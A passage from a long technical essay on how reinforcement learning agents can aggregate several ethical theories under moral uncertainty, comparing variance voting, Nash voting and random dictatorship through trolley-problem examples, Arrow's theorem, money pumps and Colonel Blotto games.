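With Sarsa targets, the utilitarian value of lying is −5 whenever the agent would then hold back. This is no better than walking away, so deontology's half-point penalty for lying decides the vote against it. Above 50% credence in utilitarianism, the agent would push after lying, which raises the utilitarian value of lying to −1 but lowers the deontological value to −4.5, because it now includes the push. Lying wins the first vote only above 53%, where the agent also pushes, so no credence should lead it to lie and then hold back. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute their trained agent's rare lapses to training, because votes are almost tied near the boundary between two policies and a small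 error in a Q-value can change the result.

The remedy predates its use in ethics. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from subagents with separate rewards. Each subagent reported its Q-values to a central arbitrator, which took the action with the highest sum. They showed that the whole agent behaves optimally if every subagent learns by Sarsa, but not if every subagent learns by Q-learning. Variance-Sarsa uses this design with theories as the subagents and a weighted sum. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which deals with agents that have ranked goals, also explains the choice of Sarsa as a way to avoid the illusion of control.

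Optimistic forecasts can also stop an agent from acting at all. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls a state where this happens an attractor. In a constructed case, two equally weighted theories each assign a reward of 10 to a different action, and taking either action ends the episode. The agent can also wait. With γ at 0.9, waiting is worth 9 under each theory if the forecast assumes that the agent will take that theory's preferred action at the next step. Waiting therefore totals 18, against 10 for collecting either reward, so the agent waits, faces the same choice again and waits forever. Under Sarsa, waiting has no value to an agent that never stops waiting, so the agent collects one of the rewards.

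### The compromise returns

In the double trolley problem, Ecoffet and Lehman's variance-voting agent chose the compromise that Nash voting had missed. It redirected the trolley whenever the two credences were fairly close, and did so over a wider range of credences as X increased.

This agent was trained only once, but a constructed calculation supports the same conclusion. It again treats the problem as one decision, with X drawn evenly from 1 to 10. The average variance is 5.22 under utilitarianism and 2.89 under deontology, so the scales, which are the square roots, are about 2.29 and 1.70.

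| People on the main track | Do nothing | Redirect onto two | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | below 57% | 57% to 80% | above 80% |
| 5 | below 31% | 31% to 80% | above 80% |
| 10 | below 14% | 14% to 80% | above 80% |

(The percentages are credences in utilitarianism.)

The upper limit stays at 80% because the people on the main track are safe whether the agent pushes or redirects, so X doesn't affect that comparison. The lower limit falls because doing nothing gets worse under utilitarianism as X rises. But when an agent rescales this choice on its own, increasing the number of people from ten to ten million lowers the limit by only about one percentage point.

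The trained agent could compromise because its votes had to reflect how good the middle option was under each theory.

### Unanimity and a single reward

Ecoffet and Lehman also proved that variance voting satisfies the *Pareto* condition, which they suspect Nash voting does not. Under this condition, the agent won't choose action a in a state where every theory rates action b at least as high and at least one theory with nonzero credence rates b higher. Suppose training has settled, so that the Q-values and variances are correct and fixed. Each theory contributes Cᵢ[Qᵢ(s, b) − μᵢ(s)]/√(σᵢ² + ε) to the total for b, and the same expression with a in place of b to the total for a. No theory contributes less to b than to a, and at least one contributes more, so b has the higher total and the agent won't choose a.

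Arrow's theorem then implies that an irrelevant alternative must sometimes change the result of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman found a case of this by adding a "doomsday" option to the trolley problem.

The proof compares single actions and takes the agent's later policy as given. A stronger result about whole policies follows from the way the rule simplifies. The mean μᵢ(s) takes the same amount off every action, so it can't change the winner, and the agent is really choosing the action with the largest

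w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a), where wᵢ = Cᵢ/√(σᵢ² + ε)

If the variances have settled, these weights are constants. Multiply each theory's Sarsa target by its weight and add them up. For two theories with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, this gives

w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + γ₁w₁Q₁(s′, a′) + γ₂w₂Q₂(s′, a′)

If both discount factors equal γ, the last two terms combine into γ[w₁Q₁(s′, a′) + w₂Q₂(s′, a′)]. The whole expression is then the Sarsa target for an ordinary agent with the single reward w₁W₁ + w₂W₂. By Russell and Zimdars' result, learning each theory's Q-function separately produces the best policy for that reward. No other policy can be better under every theory, because it would have a higher weighted total. This guarantee holds for one fixed set of credences and variances. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which the variances, and therefore the weights, never settle.

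If the discount factors differ, the last two terms don't combine, and no single reward of this form reproduces the vote. Ecoffet and Lehman set every discount factor to 1, so the problem didn't arise in their experiments. But they point out that different ethical theories may imply different discounting, since discounting determines how much priority the present has over the future.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what can go wrong with an agent that can either work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 under an objective with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 under an objective with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values together gives these totals:

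| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, the worst of the four plans.

Sarsa targets don't fix this, because the problem can occur even when the agent's forecasts are correct. In a constructed extension with equal, fixed weights on both objectives, suppose that the agent always plays and knows it will keep doing so. Playing now is worth 1.00. Working now is worth 0.3 for the work plus 0.5 for the play that follows, or 0.80. The agent therefore has no reason to change its action at any single step, even though always working would be worth three times as much as always playing.

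Pitis proves that the problem arises more generally. He assumes that each objective and the combined preference obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions agree with tomorrow's, and that the combined preference is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. The method of combination must also work for any set of objectives and give each one some influence. No method meets all these conditions if the discount factors can differ, but the conditions can be met if the factors are equal. For unequal factors, he lets the combined reward depend on the past as well as the present state, which takes one extra parameter per objective. With that information about the past, the agent in his example could recognise that it had already played and start work.

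### Tests since 2021

In 2025, Pradhan and colleagues at Texas State University and San Antonio College compared the two voting rules for use in self-driving cars, in work presented at the IEEE International Conference on Consumer Electronics. Their justice theory assigns −1 to redirecting the trolley onto someone, −2 to pushing the large man and −0.5 to lying, plus −1 for harming a human and −1 for harming someone crossing legally. Deontology assigns the same values as justice to redirecting and lying but −4 to pushing, and utilitarianism assigns −1 to every harm.

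Pradhan and colleagues also describe a scenario in which the agent can let the trolley hit X people crossing legally or redirect it onto one person crossing illegally. They measured the harms to people and animals at each combination of credence and X, and they present the results as shaded maps without numerical scores. In the animal scenario, the agent responded to the number of people in danger under variance voting, which it had not done under Nash voting. In the crossing scenario, the agent acted against deontology's preference once it had information about who was crossing legally, even though most of justice's values are close to deontology's.

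They conclude that variance voting is better in both single decisions and sequences, although they report results only for single decisions. Those results agree with theory. Under utilitarianism, the animal scenario has the same values as the classic trolley problem, so an agent that averages the variance over different values of X has to respond to X, while one that uses Nash voting has no reason to. Because the researchers judged the rules largely by this response, the comparison confirms a known difference but doesn't show that variance voting leads to better decisions overall.

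Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, combine theories without a vote. They prompt a language model to score each action from five perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. They then merge the scores into one probability for each action, using a formula from sensor engineering that gives less weight to a perspective that conflicts with the others. They use these probabilities as extra rewards to retrain an agent that has already learned its main task. In a driving game where the agent should also rescue grandmothers stuck in traffic, this method mostly met the secondary goals better than a majority vote, the highest single score or a plain average, but not the goal of staying in lane. Giving less weight to a sensor that disagrees with the rest makes sense if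 it is probably faulty, but an ethical theory that disagrees with the rest may still be correct. Under proportional say, only a low credence in the theory would justify reducing its influence.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder set of test problems, 98 grid worlds based on trolley problems, some with several trolleys and levers that require a series of decisions. The benchmark scores an agent from 0 to 1 against a strict ranking of moral norms, weighted so that a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs everything below it. In one of the harder worlds, an agent trained only to reach its destination scored 0.04, about the same as random moves, and the best method, which subtracted a penalty for moral violations from the reward, scored 0.79. None of the tested methods was a voting rule. A researcher could score a voting agent under several of the benchmark's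 rankings, treating each as a theory, to find out how much each theory gains or loses from the vote. The scores wouldn't settle which compromise is right, because each score measures success by a single ranking.

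## Options nobody chooses that change the outcome

Variance voting lets a learning agent compromise, but the weight it gives each theory depends on every action the agent could take, including those it never takes. The Borda count has a similar weakness. In the double trolley problem, adding a worse side track changed which of the other options won. A 1950 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that other voting rules share this problem.

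### Arrow's theorem

In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager named Jason has three applicants for one job. A is a single mother with no other options for work, B is the best qualified, and C comes from a poor background but has other options. Jason is unsure which of these facts matter morally.

| | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | A, B, C |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | B, C, A |
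| Consequentialism | 40% | C, A, B |

In pairwise comparisons, A beats B by 70% to 30%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 70% to 30%. The Borda count picks C. If A then withdraws, B wins, although nothing about B or C has changed. A rule that picked A or B from the three would have the same problem, since each of them also loses to another applicant. So under any rule that follows the more credible side when two applicants remain, the withdrawal of some losing applicant will change the winner.

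Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking while meeting three conditions. The first, the Pareto condition, is that if every voter ranks a above b, the overall ranking does too. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the overall ranking of a and b depends only on how each voter ranks those two. The third is that no voter is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others prefer.

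The theorem applies even when the theories are weighted by credence, because it doesn't assume that voters count equally. My Favorite Theory satisfies the first two conditions, but at any fixed set of credences it makes the most probable theory a dictator.

Ecoffet and Lehman use a different independence condition. If the agent chooses action a over b in some state, then adding a new action must not make it choose b. Arrow's condition concerns what happens when the voters' rankings change but the options stay the same. A rule can satisfy one condition and not the other. Suppose an agent calculates Borda scores over a large fixed list of conceivable options and then picks the available option with the highest score. Making another option available changes no scores, so the rule passes Ecoffet and Lehman's 2021 condition. It fails Arrow's, because a change in how one theory ranks some third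 option could reverse the order of a and b.

The two conditions are linked for a rule that uses only the theories' rankings of the available options. When a and b are the only options, such a rule can use only the theories' rankings of those two. If adding an option that isn't chosen never changes the rule's choice, the winner from a larger set must also win a two-way contest against each other option in the set. Leaving ties aside, the contests can't form a cycle as Jason's do, so they produce a ranking of the kind Arrow's theorem covers.

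### Sizes without a common scale

Variance voting uses the sizes of the gaps between options, which Arrow's theorem leaves out. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when voters' preferences have sizes but no common scale.

Independence now requires that the ranking of a and b depend only on the values each theory gives those two. Suppose utilitarianism values redirecting a trolley at −2 and doing nothing at −10. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, so we can add 10 and divide by 8 to get an equally good representation, with values of 1 and 0. A different shift and unit would also turn −2 and −10,000,000 into 1 and 0. A pair of values on its own therefore contains no more information than its order, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

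*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that people's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice that between beer and vodka for Bob. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, states that, as a consequence, a rule that rescales values before adding them cannot be independent of irrelevant alternatives if it satisfies Pareto and has no dictator.

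A defender of variance voting can point out that, without a common scale, a gap between two options can be large only in comparison with another gap under the same theory, which requires a third option. A rule that ignored third options could not distinguish a mild preference from a strong one. Any rule that uses strength of preference must therefore depend on them to some extent, so "irrelevant" is a loaded word for them. Ecoffet and Lehman accept that a deterministic rule must violate either Pareto or independence, and they note that most writers would rather keep Pareto. Variance voting satisfies Pareto, so what matters is how badly it violates independence.

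### The doomsday button

Ecoffet and Lehman tested this by adding a third outcome to the classic trolley problem. The agent can also trigger a "doomsday" event that harms many people.

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank doomsday last for every X tested, and the variance-voting agent never triggered it. But in many situations where the agent had switched the trolley, it did nothing after the doomsday option was added.

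They trained each agent only once, on a grid where theories vote on single moves, but a constructed calculation that treats the problem as one decision gives an effect in the same direction. Like the earlier calculations, it averages the variance over values of X from 1 to 10. Adding doomsday raises utilitarianism's scale from 2.60 to about 140 and deontology's from 0.5 to about 4.5. Because the agent divides each theory's values by its scale, both theories' votes on the choice between switching and doing nothing shrink, but utilitarianism's shrink by a factor about six times as large.

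| People on the track | Credence in utilitarianism needed to switch, without doomsday | With doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

An agent with equal credences and ten people on the track would therefore switch if it could not cause a disaster, and let the ten be hit if it could. Ecoffet and Lehman explain that both theories use some of their voting power to oppose doomsday, but utilitarianism uses more, which leaves it less for deciding whether to switch.

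If doomsday is worth −3,000 under utilitarianism instead of −300, the last figure in the table rises to 97%. The worse the disaster is under utilitarianism, the less utilitarianism counts in deciding whether a trolley hits ten people or one. Replacing doomsday with an act worth −20 under utilitarianism and −300 under deontology has the opposite effect, lowering the credence needed to switch for ten people to below 1%. Such situations aren't rare, because most agents that can do anything useful can also do something terrible.

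The defence from strength of preference doesn't cover this case. We do learn something about the two theories from doomsday, because we can compare their other gaps with it. But a designer knows what each theory implies about doomsday whether or not the agent can reach the button, so if the information matters, it should matter in both versions of the problem.

Under Nash voting, the button made no difference to the trained agent, whether each vote reduced a theory's budget by the vote's absolute size or by its square. Ecoffet and Lehman conjecture that Nash voting satisfies independence and violates Pareto, based on this experiment and the fact that Nash equilibria are often inefficient.

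The experiment's result has a less flattering explanation. When two theories vote on a single decision, the one with more credence can always win. That makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense while the credences stay fixed, and a dictatorship satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The agent ignored the button for the same reason that it ignored compromises.

Under Nash voting, an option the agent never takes can still affect later decisions. In the earlier constructed example of a threat, deontology had to spend two-thirds of its votes to be sure of blocking an action it rated as terrible. The agent didn't take that action, but because it was available, utilitarianism could win the next vote.

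### Changing what the variance measures

The obvious repair is to delete any option that is worse than some other option under every theory before calculating the variances. This removes doomsday from the experiment. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the repair fails as soon as the agent has some credence in a third theory that favours doomsday, because doomsday then has to stay in. In the constructed example, suppose such a theory has a credence of 0.1% and is indifferent between switching and doing nothing. Doomsday still has no chance of winning, but the credence in utilitarianism needed to switch for ten people rises from 37% to about 78%. It would rise just as far if the third theory had a credence of one in a billion.

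Ecoffet and Lehman also mention counting only the actions that the agent's current policy takes, but they don't develop the idea. Their agent's policy picks one action in each state, and a single action has no variance, so the idea would need either a policy that sometimes acts at random or a way to compare actions across states.

A more thorough repair is to measure the variance once, over all possible options instead of the available ones. Each theory then has the same scale in every decision, and adding a button to a particular trolley problem does not change that scale, so the rule satisfies the 2021 independence condition. It still violates Arrow's, because changing the value a theory assigns to some remote possibility would change that theory's scale and therefore its influence on every decision.

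There are infinitely many possible options, and a theory such as total utilitarianism sets no limit on how good or bad they can be, so its variance may be undefined. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord deal with this by giving the options weights that sum to one, like probabilities, so that extreme options can count for very little. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, reports that they take these weights from the agent's fundamental prior credences, roughly the probabilities the agent would give to the options before seeing any evidence.

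Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the priors she once had. Using her current credences about which options are available would avoid this, but he argues that doing so effectively brings back the original rule and its problems. He also cites the economist Marcus Pivato, who objected in 2022 that the weighting has no justification beyond the theory's need for it.

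A calculation based on the doomsday problem supports Pivato's complaint. Suppose the only possible options are switching, doing nothing and doomsday, and the first two share equally the weight that doomsday doesn't have. The agent keeps these weights whether or not it can reach the button.

| Weight on doomsday | Credence in utilitarianism needed to switch for ten people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46% |
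| 1 in 1,000 | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 76% |
| 1 in 3 | 78% |

With a fixed comparison set, the button no longer changes the result, but the weight on doomsday does. A designer would struggle to say whether that weight should be one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. When she sets the weights, she is choosing an exchange rate between theories, which variance voting was supposed to let her avoid.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also use weights in their book, but they tentatively limit the comparison to the available options. They think nobody could work out how an option ranks among all conceivable ones, whereas a person can at least roughly list what she could do now. Their weights, like the measure in the Borda count, serve only to keep the result the same when someone splits one option into two.

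Gustafsson replies that this doesn't help when the agent gains a second option that merely has the same value as an existing one under every theory. The new option adds its own weight, which changes the variances. In a constructed example, one theory values options A, B and C at 2, 0 and 0, another values them at 0, 2 and 1, and the three options have equal weight. The agent chooses A if its credence in the first theory is above 53.6%. Adding a duplicate of C with the same weight raises that threshold to 55.1%, so an agent with 54% credence switches from A to B, even though it would choose neither C nor the duplicate.

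The book concedes that its version lets the removal of a losing option change the winner, as in Jason's case, and says it would be reasonable to reject the version for that reason. It discusses two reasons to object to this dependence on losing options. One is that voters could exploit it by misreporting their rankings, but theories can't do that. The other is that an agent whose choices run in a circle might trade A for B, B for C, and C for a slightly worse version of A, and so lose something each time round. The book cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that such an agent can avoid this loss. Gustafsson disagrees, arguing that even minimal reasoning backwards from later choices defeats Ahmed's defence.

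Neither reply deals with the doomsday case, where nobody misreports anything and the agent makes only one choice. It seems wrong for the agent to let ten people be hit because of a button it would never press.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that always give the same result for the same votes. Random dictatorship avoids the theorem by drawing a theory at random, with probability proportional to credence, and following it. No theory is certain to prevail, so there is no dictator in Arrow's sense. If every theory prefers a to b, the agent never picks b while a is available. Adding an option that no theory ranks first changes none of the probabilities, so the doomsday button is harmless as long as every theory prefers something else. Ecoffet and Lehman note that this is the only random rule that satisfies a set of conditions published by the philosopher Allan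 Gibbard in 1977, which are closely related to Arrow's.

The drawback is No Compromise, since the agent never redirects the trolley in the double trolley problem, no matter how close to ideal both theories consider that option. Another random rule can choose compromises while satisfying Arrow's conditions. Sewell, MacKay and McLean found it by relaxing Gibbard's conditions, in a 2009 paper that Ecoffet and Lehman cite.

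All such rules still face Ecoffet and Lehman's objection about a theory with 0.1% credence that favours a catastrophe. In their example, the theory is hostile to all technology and favours shutting down the internet forever, an action the two main theories rate at −1,000 and −10,000.

How serious this is depends on the number of draws. For one draw, the theory that rates the action at −10,000 rates its own favourite at 100, so the 0.1% risk costs it about 10 points in expectation. It loses twice as much from the 39.9% chance that the agent follows the other main theory, whose favourite it rates at 50. A theory that weighs risks by their expected value has little reason to single out the button. It has much more reason if the agent draws again at every step, because the probability of pressing the button then passes one half after 693 steps. (These calculations are constructed.)

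Drawing only once, over whole policies, would avoid this, but Ecoffet and Lehman's doubts about revised credences and about many teams with separate draws remain. The problem with revisions has a partial answer, again constructed here. The designer draws one number between 0 and 1, reserves the lowest numbers for the extreme theory in proportion to its credence, and keeps the same number after every revision. Revisions then add no risk while the theory's credence stays at 0.1%, and if it rises to 0.2%, the total risk is 0.2%, however many revisions there are. The problem with many teams is harder, since a thousand agents drawing once each are as dangerous as one agent drawing a thousand times. The teams could agree to share one number, which would bring the chance of any agent pressing the button back to one in a thousand, but if any agent did press it, all of them would.

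## Policies that cycle and votes that never settle

Jason's three job applicants form a cycle, because each loses a two-way vote to one of the others. For a single hire, this only means the winner depends on who else applies. But an agent that holds a vote at every step can go round such a cycle forever. Training can also fail to settle, either because adopting each policy shifts the votes towards another, or because the theories have no stable way to divide a vote budget.

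### Moving in circles

In a constructed example, an agent can be in state A, B or C. It has equal credence in three theories. The first ranks the states A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. At every step the agent can stay or make one particular move.

| State | Possible move | Theories for moving | Theory for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | to C | second and third | first |
| C | to B | first and second | third |
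| B | to A | first and third | second |

With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the agent always moves. My Favorite Option gives the same result, and so does variance voting if the agent rescales each decision separately. Even if the credences are unequal, the agent circles whenever each theory has less than half the credence, as in Jason's case.

Requiring a larger majority makes such cycles rarer but doesn't rule them out, as Gustafsson points out. With ten states and ten theories whose rankings rotate in the same way, each move round the circle has the support of 90% of the credence.

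A single Borda vote on all three states gives a tie, because each state comes first, second and last once and so scores zero. The agent can pick any of them and stay there. With Jason's credences of 30%, 30% and 40%, C wins the single vote, but voting on one move at a time would still make the agent cycle. Variance-Sarsa avoids this kind of cycle once its scales have settled, because it then maximises one weighted total, which can't increase at every step of a cycle.

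Better forecasts don't stop the Borda agent from circling. Suppose each theory assigns 2 to a step that ends in its favourite state, 1 to its second choice and 0 to its last, and gives later steps slightly less weight. If the agent is in A and will keep circling, the first theory favours staying and the second favours leaving. The third theory ranks A second, but it also favours leaving, because moving takes the agent straight to C, the theory's favourite, while staying delays that. The same reasoning applies in B and C. Endless circling is the only stable policy, because under each of the other seven fixed policies there is a state in which two theories would vote to change the action.

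On these figures, circling isn't obviously bad, because each theory averages 1 per step, as if the three were taking turns. It becomes a problem when moving carries a penalty.

### Paying to stay in the same place

Suppose the agent starts with A and accepts a move to C, then to B, and finally to A−, which is A with a small loss. All three theories rank A− below A, so the agent ends up with something worse than it started with according to every theory. This is a *value pump*, the moral version of the money pump that economists and philosophers use to argue against cyclic preferences. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman raised the problem against My Favorite Option in 2014. My Favorite Theory avoids this problem unless the favourite theory itself has cyclic preferences.

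An agent that knows the offers in advance can stop this particular pump by reasoning backwards from the last offer, a method called *backward induction*. If it reached the last offer, it would swap B for A−. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A−, and two of the three theories prefer C to that. The agent will refuse the second offer, so accepting the first gets it C. It trades once, keeps C and never pays. The philosopher Frederic Schick made this kind of reply in 1986.

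Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer with a different sequence of offers. The agent again starts with A, but now accepting any offer ends the trading. The first offer is to pay a little to keep A. If the agent declines, the second is to swap A for B, and if it declines again, the third is to swap A for C.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Theories for accepting |
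|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− | B | first and third |
| Second | B | C | first and second |
| Third | C | A | second and third |

The table is best read from the bottom. The agent would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would lead to C. It would therefore accept the second, so refusing the first would lead to B. Two theories rank A− above B, so the agent accepts the first offer and pays. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, and A is better than A− under every theory. The agent loses here because it anticipates its later choices. Q-values learned with Sarsa contain the same kind of forecast, so they don't prevent this.

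The loss can also be large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the sequence so that the first offer costs just over a million dollars and each later offer costs one cent less. If one cent never outweighs the difference between two neighbouring options, the agent accepts the first offer.

A well-known weakness of backward induction is that it assumes the agent will choose rationally even in situations it could reach only by having chosen irrationally. An earlier pump by Rabinowicz, in which the exploiter repeats every refused offer, depends on that assumption, but the newer one relies on a weaker assumption. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational, so the agent can still trust its later choices. If refusing the second were rational too, the agent would end up with C, but it prefers B, so it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first therefore leads to B, and the agent prefers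 A−, which contradicts the supposition. Gustafsson thinks this sort of minimal backward reasoning defeats Ahmed's defence of agents with cyclic preferences, which MacAskill and colleagues cite. The weakness also matters less for a machine that runs the same voting rule in every state, since there is little reason to expect the rule to change after an unusual choice.

Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) considers several other ways out. One is to choose among the final results of all available plans, using the uncovered set that Tarsney recommended for moral uncertainty. In the original pump, this rules out A−, because A beats it and does at least as well against everything else. But the rule permits B, so the agent may accept the first two offers in order to get B. If the agent reconsiders its plan at every step, it finds only B and A− left at the last offer and takes A−, despite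 having planned to stop at B.

Another way out is to describe the results more finely. An agent might prefer A− to B but not prefer "A− when I could have had A for free" to B. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that if any such distinction were allowed, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. This way out helps a voting agent even less, because the distinction affects the vote only if the theories attach value to it.

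The agent could also make a plan and stick to it. In a constructed example, a Borda vote on the four possible results gives A a score of 1, C 0.33, B −0.33 and A− −1, so the agent plans to refuse every offer. A wins outright only because A− is on the ballot; without it, the other three tie. To keep A, the agent must then ignore the majority for C at the third offer, which means giving up the principle that the right choice at any point depends only on the results it can still reach.

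### Training that alternates between two policies

Ecoffet and Lehman constructed the next example to show that Variance-Sarsa doesn't always converge. Every theory in it has consistent preferences and correct Q-values, but the scales for variance voting depend on where the agent goes.

The agent has a credence of one half in each of two theories. It first chooses between two options, here called left and right. Going left leads to a total of 0 under theory 1 and 100 under theory 2, and going right does the reverse. Either way, the agent then makes a second choice. The theories agree on this choice, so its outcome is never in doubt, but the choice still affects the variances. The published variances imply that the better option in the second choice scores 20 points higher under the theory that won the first vote and 4 points higher under the theory that lost it.

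At the first choice, both theories have a variance of 2,500. At the second, after the agent has gone left, theory 1 has a variance of 4 and theory 2 has a variance of 100. The agent visits each of these states once per episode, so the averages are

theory 1: (2,500 + 4)/2 = 1,252

theory 2: (2,500 + 100)/2 = 1,300

At the first choice, each theory puts one option 50 points above its mean and the other 50 below. The total vote for going left is

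½ × (−50)/√1,252 + ½ × 50/√1,300 ≈ −0.013

and the total for going right is about +0.013. A policy of going left therefore produces scales that favour going right. Once the agent switches, the two variances change places, and the vote favours going left again. A theory that wins the first vote gets a second decision in which it has more at stake, and this reduces the size of all its votes.

With these numbers, the problem arises only if the credence in theory 1 is between about 49.5% and 50.5%. In a constructed variant where the gap is 200 points instead of 20, the agent alternates at any credence between about 31% and 69%. Which policy it ends up with then depends on when training stops, and the difference is worth 100 points to each theory.

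Ecoffet and Lehman suggest a policy that chooses at random. If the agent goes left half the time, it visits both second decisions equally often, both average variances are 1,276, and the vote on the first choice is a tie, so the vote doesn't favor changing the policy. They outline an algorithm called *Variance-PG* to find such policies. It is a policy gradient (PG) method, which means it adjusts the probability of each action in small steps. The vote totals determine the direction of each step.

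In the example, such adjustments should work. If the agent starts going left more than half the time, theory 2's average variance rises above theory 1's, and the vote then favours going right. Ecoffet and Lehman only hypothesise that the algorithm would always converge with perfect training. The randomness would be safer than drawing a theory at random, because once Variance-PG had settled, the agent would randomise only between actions that tied for the highest vote. It would never choose an action that nearly all the credence opposed.

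Variance voting was mostly stable in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, except in the trolley problem with a guard, where the agent's behaviour oscillated around an equilibrium. They thought that adjusting the training settings, for example by gradually reducing the size of the updates, might fix this.

### Vote budgets with no stable split

Nash voting was much less stable, perhaps partly because theories that split a limited budget across several votes can lack a fixed strategy worth keeping.

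In the constructed example, two theories with credences of 60% and 40% each spread one budget over two votes. After weighting by credence, the stronger theory can cast 0.6 votes in total and the weaker 0.4. However the stronger theory divides its budget, it casts at most 0.3 in one of the votes, and the weaker theory can win that vote by spending its whole budget there. But if the weaker theory keeps to any fixed division, the stronger can win both votes by casting slightly more in each, for a total of just over 0.4. One theory can therefore always do better by changing its strategy, so the game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies.

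Game theorists call contests like this Colonel Blotto games, after an imaginary commander who must divide his troops between several battlefields without knowing how the enemy will divide theirs. A predictable plan can usually be beaten, so good play is random. The two-vote game also has a random solution. The table gives the share of its budget that each theory spends on the first vote.

| | Weaker spends nothing | Weaker spends half | Weaker spends everything |
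|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger spends a quarter | stronger wins both | weaker wins first vote | weaker wins first vote |
| Stronger spends half | weaker wins second vote | stronger wins both | weaker wins first vote |
| Stronger spends three quarters | weaker wins second vote | weaker wins second vote | stronger wins both |

Suppose both votes matter equally and a coin toss settles any tie. If each theory picks one of its three strategies with equal probability, neither can gain by changing. The weaker theory then wins one of the two votes in two episodes out of three, or a third of all the votes, which is not far below its credence.

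With two contested votes, the stronger theory has a safe fixed strategy only if half its weighted budget exceeds all of its rival's, which requires more than two thirds of the credence. With ten contested votes, it needs more than ten elevenths, or about 91%. Longer episodes therefore make a stable outcome less likely.

Ecoffet and Lehman ran an experiment close to this game but left it out of their main results. The agent faced the double trolley problem twice in one episode, with a single budget for both. Training was completely unstable, and they write that it is unclear whether a stable equilibrium exists. The theories disagree in both problems, so the experiment has the structure of a Blotto game, though they don't give the explanation proposed here.

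The test procedure would also have hidden a random solution, because it replaced each network's random votes with their average. In the two-vote game, each theory spends on average half its budget on the first vote. If both always spend that average, the stronger theory wins both votes every time, whereas under the random strategies it wins both in only one episode out of three.

The same game may explain some of the pointless lies in the problem with the guard. To get the large man pushed, utilitarianism has to win the vote on lying and then the vote on pushing, while deontology can prevent the push by winning either. With 60% credence, utilitarianism is the stronger theory in the table. In the three cells where deontology wins only the second vote, the agent lies but doesn't push. Some of these lies would remain in this game even if both theories voted perfectly, although Ecoffet and Lehman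 blamed such lies on imperfect training.

Poor training could also be a cause. The networks voted on several moves in each problem, and Ecoffet and Lehman had not tuned the training settings much. The explanation also covers only part of the range of credences. If each trolley problem were decided by one vote, the repeated double trolley problem would lack a stable solution under the absolute cost when the stronger theory had between 50% and 67% of the credence. If the maps kept changing when one theory had 90%, that would suggest poor training.

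## Changing credences and plans that every theory rejects, 2022 onwards

The voting rules described so far use credences that stay fixed while the agent acts. But a designer may become more confident in a theory after the agent is in use. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted to allow such changes without retraining. They gave their networks the credences as an input and trained them in simulation on many different values, so the designer can later enter new credences and get a policy the agent has already learned. They leave open how an agent could revise its credences from its own experience.

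The method can handle changes to the agent's credences between episodes, but credences stay fixed within each training episode, so the agent's forecasts assume that they won't change. This assumption can cause a mistake in the problem with the guard (the credences here are constructed). With five people on the track and equal, fixed scales, the agent lies to the guard if its credence in utilitarianism is above 53%, and once it has lied, it pushes the man if that credence is above 50%. If it lies at 55% and the designer then lowers its credence to 45%, it doesn't push the man, and the lie has served no purpose. Its forecast would have been correct if its credences had stayed the same.

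### Credences that depend on the action

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) lets credences vary even between the actions available at one moment. It treats a credence as the share of people who favour a theory, usually measured with simplified dilemmas, and argues that an agent should adjust the credence to the circumstances.

The example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either a room full of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. Its deontological rule is to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, and this rule favours saving the patient. A utilitarian calculation favours saving the insulin, but it depends on how long the blockade will last, which a small robot with little time can't predict well.

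A *contextual feature* gives each pair of action a and theory i a number g(a, i), above 0 and at most 1, which is low if the theory's evaluation of that action is unreliable in the circumstances. The robot multiplies each credence by this number and rescales the results so that they sum to one for each action:

adjusted credence in theory i for action a = Cᵢg(a, i) / [C₁g(a, 1) + … + Cₙg(a, n)]

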